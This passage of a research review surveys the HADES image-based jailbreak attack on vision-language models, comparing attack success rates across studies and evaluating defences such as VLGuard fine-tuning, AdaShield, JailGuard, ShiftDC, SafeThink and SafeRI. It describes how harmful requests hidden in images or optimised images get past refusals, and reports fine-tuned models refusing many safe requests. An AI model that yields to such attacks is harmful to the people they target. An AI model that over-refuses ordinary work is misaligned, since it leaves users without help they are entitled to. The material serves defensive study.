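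Two studies from 2026 reused the HADES test set. One, *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, February 2026), tested models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Attacks succeeded 69.07% of the time against one of these models, R1-Onevision, without any added defence, compared with 19.13% against Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was trained from. Ghosal and colleagues call this loss of safety a "reasoning tax on safety", an idea close to Li and colleagues' inverse alignment tax.

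Their way of counting makes the rates higher than a single attempt would. They collected three responses to every request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of them harmful. If s is the average success rate of a single response, the rate over three independent responses can be at most

1 − (1 − s)³

It reaches that maximum when every request is equally likely to succeed. R1-Onevision's single-response rate, s, must therefore lie between about 32% and 69%. If Ghosal and colleagues counted the same way for Qwen2.5-VL, its rate lies between about 7% and 19%. The ranges don't overlap, so repeated sampling alone cannot explain the difference. Some of the difference may still come from the reasoning, because a harmful passage in it counted as a success even when the final answer was safe.

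*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) reported that Qwen3.5-9B responded safely to 94.89% of HADES inputs without added defences, an attack success rate of 5.11%. The rate was 2.09% for the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, 3.60% for the 2-billion-parameter model, and 4.13% for Meta's 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and the temperature was zero.

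These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 2,250, but some do not out of 750, so Ma and colleagues may have tested three versions of each of the 750 requests. If some versions contained only part of the attack, the average would understate how often the complete attack succeeds.

### Why the rates do not form a trend

Arranged by date, the later results fall, rise and fall again:

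| Date | Model | ASR (%) | Requests | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | LLaVA-1.5 | 42.50 | HarmBench | The response answers the harmful request |
| December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.53 | Newly written | Harm, alignment and detail each score at least 3 |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | Newly written | Harm, alignment and detail each score at least 3 |
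| February 2026 | R1-Onevision | 69.07 | HADES | Any of three responses is harmful, in the reasoning or the answer |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | 5.11 | HADES | The response is harmful |

*HADES on models without added defences, from Weng and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues and Ma and colleagues.*

The attack's success rate was 71.60% on Gemini Pro Vision in March 2024 and 24.53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. Comparing the two directly could be misleading. Google may well have made its models safer in between, but the later test also used different requests and did not count responses with too little detail as successes. On LLaVA-1.5, changing only the judge moved the rate by 22 points.

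The attack also changed between studies. Weng and colleagues used all three parts together, whereas Ghosal and colleagues describe a test set in which each request comes with one of three kinds of image. Developers have had access to the HADES data since 2024 and may have used it, or something like it, in safety training. If so, a low rate would partly reflect training against this particular attack.

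### Did better reading make the attack stronger?

Li and colleagues' prediction has not held up for newer models. On MM-Vet, a test of image understanding that includes reading text, LLaVA-1.5 scored 30.6 out of 100 in Weng and colleagues' study, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 79.29 in Ma and colleagues'. HADES succeeded 90.26% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, but its success rate on Qwen3.5-9B was 85 points lower. Differences in judging are unlikely to explain all of that drop, because the largest gap between the two judges for HADES in Weng and colleagues' test was 47 points, for InstructBLIP.

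The reasoning behind the prediction could still be correct. In the formula r × c, better reading increases r, which raises the success rate if c stays the same. But developers were also changing how their models respond to harmful requests. Once a model reads nearly every term correctly, r is close to 1 and the success rate depends almost entirely on c.

The comparison between R1-Onevision and Qwen2.5-VL supports the same conclusion. Training for reasoning probably changed the model's willingness to answer much more than its ability to read a short term, and the attack's success rate more than tripled. The three Qwen3.5 models also show no consistent relationship between image understanding and vulnerability. The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on MM-Vet than the 2-billion-parameter one (79.45 against 70.76), but the attack succeeded against it less often. The 9-billion-parameter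 model had almost the same MM-Vet score as the 4-billion-parameter one, but the attack succeeded against it more than twice as often.

A direct test would compare one model's responses when each term was in the text and when it was in the image, and record whether the model had read the term correctly. Li and colleagues' ablation made this comparison for models from early 2024 but did not separate misread requests from correctly read ones.

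## Defences from 2024 to 2026 and what they cost

Li and colleagues argued that models fail against HADES because their training data had no examples of refusing in the two tasks the attack depends on, reading text in an image and describing a picture. Their defence, contrastive harmlessness LoRA, adds these by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on 2,286 examples that pair harmful requests with harmless ones.

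In each pair of reading examples, both examples use the same image of a written harmful term. The model should name the term and then refuse if the instruction is harmful, and answer if it is harmless. In each pair of describing examples, the instruction stays the same and the picture changes. The model should describe an ordinary picture but decline to describe a harmful one. A model that used only the text or only the image would get some of these examples wrong.

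The attack success rate fell from 79.20% to 6.67% without the optimised image, and from 89.53% to 5.07% with it. The score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general ability with images, fell by about 9%, from 63.40 to 57.90, though Li and colleagues consider this loss insignificant.

Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the first half of the HADES data and tested it on the second half. Both halves have requests from the same language model, pictures from the same image generator and terms written in the same way. The result shows that the model learned to refuse HADES inputs, but it might not refuse harmful images made differently. They also did not measure over-refusal. Testing the model on harmless words in the HADES format would have shown whether it was refusing because of the format or the harmful content.

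### Safety fine-tuning and over-refusal

Zong and colleagues released the VLGuard training set in February 2024, before HADES, so it is a better test of whether refusals generalise. It has about 2,000 unsafe examples and 1,000 harmless ones. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on it, adding 5,000 ordinary examples to preserve helpfulness. Training took less than two hours per model.

HADES's success rate fell from 42.5% to zero on LLaVA-1.5 and from 22.0% to 3.0% on the smaller MiniGPT-4, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, the stricter of the two judges. On Qwen-VL it fell only from 11.0% to 8.5%. The models' average score on MM-Vet, which tests image understanding, rose by 0.4 points.

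A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that score doesn't show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (January 2025), Ding, Li and colleagues checked this by giving two newer models requests from MSSBench, a test in which the picture determines whether a request is safe. A request for help practising a golf swing, for instance, might be safe if the picture shows a driving range but unsafe if it shows a crowded room. The table shows how often the models refused the safe requests after VLGuard training.

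| Fine-tuned model | Text only | Related safe image | White image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.62 | 32.57 | 42.15 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 37.95 | 42.50 | 48.65 |

*Refusal rate for safe requests in percent, from Ding and colleagues.*

Before the training, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL responded correctly to over 99% of the safe requests with their related images. Afterwards, InternVL2.5 refused nearly half of the safe requests when they came with a white image. Most of that over-refusal also occurred without an image, whereas in Qwen2-VL the white image more than doubled the over-refusal rate. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model hardly changed and still responded correctly to more than 95% after training, so the training's effect on safe requests depends heavily on the model.

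Fine-tuning also made Qwen2-VL worse at ordinary tasks. Its score on a test with several images per question fell from 62.90 to 45.79. Weng and colleagues saw no such loss on MM-Vet, but they tested older models on single images.

Ding and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to the example answers in VLGuard, most of which are short apologies. They had a larger model rewrite these answers to explain what made each request unsafe. With the new answers, Qwen2-VL responded correctly to 91.19% of the safe requests, up from 64.37%, and InternVL2.5 to 88.33%, up from 63.33%. But correct responses in the unsafe situations fell from 62.07% to 22.99% for Qwen2-VL and from 60.33% to 35.44% for InternVL2.5.

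The sum of the two accuracies shows whether a model got better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones or just refused less. If it refused a fixed share of requests whatever the picture showed, the accuracies would add up to about 100. For InternVL2.5, the sum was 124 with either set of answers, so the rewriting only made the model refuse less. For Qwen2-VL, the sum fell from 126 to 114, so that model also got worse at telling the situations apart.

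### Warning prompts and attack detectors

Some defences do not change the model's weights. AdaShield adds a warning to the input that tells the model to check the image for harmful content before answering. In its stronger version, a language model helps refine the warning.

JailGuard and CIDER try to detect attacks. JailGuard makes several copies of the input, rotates the image in each by a random angle and compares the responses, treating large differences as a sign of an attack. CIDER looks for optimised images by removing noise from the image and measuring how much this changes the image's similarity to the request. Weng and colleagues made the model refuse whenever either detector reported an attack.

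| Model | No defence | AdaShield | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.6 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 37.2 | 26.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 49.5 | 29.2 | 24.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 26.1 | 29.9 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 22.7 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 19.7 | 24.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 |

*MM-Vet scores out of 100, from Weng and colleagues.*

AdaShield gave the best trade-off between protection and lost capability. It cut the average success rate of HADES from 26.4% to 2.8% and barely changed the average MM-Vet score, although LLaVA-1.5's score halved.

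Both detectors lowered every model's score, probably by mistaking ordinary questions for attacks. If each false alarm replaces an answer with a refusal that scores zero, and false alarms are equally common on easy and hard questions, then JailGuard blocked about 81% of the ordinary questions put to the smaller MiniGPT-4 (1 − 4.4/22.7), but only 7% of those put to LLaVA-1.5.

JailGuard was also the weakest defence against HADES. It detected 83% of the attacks on Qwen-VL but only 31% of those on LLaVA-1.5, where the success rate fell from 42.5% to 29.0%. Weng and colleagues suggest that JailGuard relies on the model's own refusals. If a model answers every rotated copy, the detector has little to compare, so JailGuard may help the most vulnerable models least. Weng and colleagues tested CIDER only on attacks that consist entirely of an optimised image, so their results don't show how well it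 works against HADES.

### Correcting the activations

Two further methods, CMRM and ShiftDC, assume that the backbone can still refuse but that the image prevents it. Both change the model's activations as it runs and need no retraining.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) introduced CMRM in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 1,110 harmful requests that made sense without a picture. It responded unsafely to 1.91% of them as text alone, 56.87% with a blank image and 61.53% with a harmless photograph. In a plot of the activations, inputs with images lay in a different region from text-only inputs. They concluded that the refusals the backbone had learned on text did not carry over to the new region.

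CMRM estimates the shift by processing the request with and without a meaningless image. It then moves the activations of the real input back by that amount. The better version cut the unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 68.03% to 66.14%. VLGuard training achieved a lower unsafe rate of 0.23% on the same requests, so CMRM's advantage is that it avoids retraining.

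ShiftDC removes only the safety-related part of the estimated shift, whereas CMRM removes all of it, including any part that helps the model use the image. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, based ShiftDC on the finding that images move activations towards those of safe requests. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to tell safe from unsafe text requests. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in the middle layers, but when the requests came with images, they labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. The shift was also more closely aligned with the safe direction when an attack succeeded (a cosine similarity above 0.7) than when it failed (below 0.2).

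ShiftDC first needs a safety direction, s. At a given layer, it takes the average activation for safe text requests and subtracts the average for unsafe ones. It then handles each new input in five steps:

1. The model writes a caption for the image.
2. It processes the request once with the image and once with the caption instead, which gives two activations, x_image and x_caption.
3. ShiftDC subtracts one from the other to get the shift caused by the image, m = x_image − x_caption.
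4. It calculates how much of m lies along s.
5. It subtracts that part from x_image and passes the result, x̂, to the later layers.

The formula for the corrected activation is

x̂ = x_image − ((m · s) / ‖s‖²) s

where m · s is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖s‖² is the squared length of s.

Suppose an activation had only two entries, one for how safe the request appears and one for the colour of an object in the picture. Let s = (2, 0), x_caption = (−1, 1) and x_image = (2, 4). The shift m is then (3, 3). Since m · s = 6 and ‖s‖² = 4, the part along s is 6/4 × (2, 0) = (3, 0). Subtracting it gives

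x̂ = (2, 4) − (3, 0) = (−1, 4)

The safety entry is back at −1, the value it had with the caption, and the colour entry is still 4. In a real model, s has thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

The corrected activation always has the same safety component as the captioned version, so the method depends on an accurate caption. If the caption misstated the term in a HADES image, the request would still look harmless after the correction.

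Neither paper tested its method on HADES. The closest test is MM-SafetyBench, which also combines generated pictures with written terms. On LLaVA-1.5, ShiftDC reduced the average attack success rate from 70.5% to 43.6%, slightly below AdaShield's 45.8%. Zou and colleagues counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

The remaining 43.6% comes mostly from five of the 13 categories. Zou and colleagues list the other eight separately for LLaVA-1.5, and the average across those eight fell from about 53% to 10%. If all categories count equally, the remaining five must still have averaged about 97%, compared with about 92% for text requests without an image. The model rarely refused those text requests, so ShiftDC had few refusals to restore.

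ShiftDC reduced general ability only slightly. LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 30.4, and Qwen-VL's from 40.9 to 39.7. False alarms rose by at most 1.6 percentage points, but Zou and colleagues measured them on ordinary image questions, where over-refusal is least likely. ShiftDC also slows the model down, because the model has to write a caption first.

The same analysis helps to explain why AdaShield can reduce a model's general performance. The defence's warning moved the activations of both safe and unsafe inputs towards the unsafe side, which would make the model refuse more of both. The size of the reduction is uncertain. Zou and colleagues found that AdaShield lowered Qwen-VL's MM-Vet score by 11.8 points and LLaVA-1.5's by 3.3, whereas Weng and colleagues found no loss for Qwen-VL and a loss of 15.4 points for LLaVA-1.5.

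### Intervening during the answer

ShiftDC makes its correction before the model starts to answer. SafeThink and SafeRI monitor the answer as the model writes it and intervene only if it seems to be turning harmful.

Ghosal and colleagues designed SafeThink for models that write out their reasoning. A separate safety model scores each step. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Sampling up to 20 alternative steps without the phrase did not bring the score above the threshold.

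On HADES, SafeThink cut the attack success rate against R1-Onevision from 69.07% to 5.65%, while AdaShield left it at 43.78%. SafeThink had some advantage on this test, because Ghosal and colleagues chose its phrase using 500 examples from four benchmarks, including HADES. Still, choosing a short general phrase allows much less overfitting to a test set than training thousands of weights does.

SafeThink had little effect on ordinary use. Across five models, average accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, went from 63.51% to 63.46%. The average response time to jailbreak prompts rose by about 0.3 seconds from 7.6 seconds. A stricter threshold lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy more, from 65.0% to 61.4%. Mathematical questions seldom sound dangerous, so MathVista is a weak test of over-refusal.

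Ma and colleagues built SafeRI from a risk detector and a LoRA that can be switched on and off. The detector is a single small layer that reads the model's final activation before each new token and estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the LoRA switches on for the next eight tokens, and each further estimate above 0.8 restarts the count. While the LoRA is off, the model runs on its original weights.

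To train the two parts, Ma and colleagues cut off unsafe answers just before the first harmful content. The detector learned to recognise that point, and the LoRA learned to continue from it with a short transition to a safe response.

They compared SafeRI with the same LoRA left on all the time, and with preference training, which teaches a model to favour safe responses over unsafe ones. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous and refuses unsafe ones. The general score is the average of three tests of image understanding.

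| Defence | Safe responses on HADES (%) | XSTest (%) | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 | 90.50 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI | 98.31 | 90.50 | 67.64 |
| LoRA always on | 100.00 | 81.33 | 60.44 |
| Preference training | 99.91 | 86.89 | 44.95 |

*Results for Qwen3.5-9B, from Ma and colleagues.*

SafeRI prevented about two-thirds of the harmful responses while barely reducing general ability. Leaving the LoRA on prevented the rest but lowered the general score by 7.41 points and the XSTest score by 9.17. Preference training was almost as safe on HADES but lowered the general score by a third. Since Qwen3.5-9B already resisted HADES well, the two always-active defences improve safety by only a few percentage points while greatly reducing ability.

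SafeRI did not help every model. With Llama 3.2 Vision, safe responses on HADES went from 95.87% to 95.68%, and the XSTest score fell from 89.56% to 85.50%. The same LoRA reached 98.00% on HADES when it was always on, which suggests that the detector missed some harmful answers the LoRA could have corrected, or caught them too late.

SafeRI's detector can also react to harmless text. Between 3.87% and 7.95% of its first activations in the Qwen models were false alarms. On 20 harmful examples, SafeRI took 8.9 seconds per response, compared with 7.5 for the undefended model.

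### Attackers who know of the defence

A defence that stops an existing attack may fail once an attacker adapts to the defence. For example, an attacker could optimise a new image against a fine-tuned model's weights. These studies did not test any of the nine defences against an attack redesigned around it.

Weng and colleagues generated their attacks before running them on the defended models. Li and colleagues don't report optimising a new image against their fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5. The optimised image made the attack stronger on the original model but slightly weaker on the fine-tuned one, as would be expected if the image suited only the original weights. The 5.07% may therefore understate how well an attack with a new image could work.

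Ma and colleagues tested SafeRI against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target's answers. PAIR can therefore adjust to a defended model's answers, but it has no information about the detector and isn't designed to evade it. After ten attempts, it succeeded on 25.31% of requests to the undefended Qwen3.5-9B and 24.06% with SafeRI. The percentages fit a test of 320 requests, which would make the difference four requests, well within chance.
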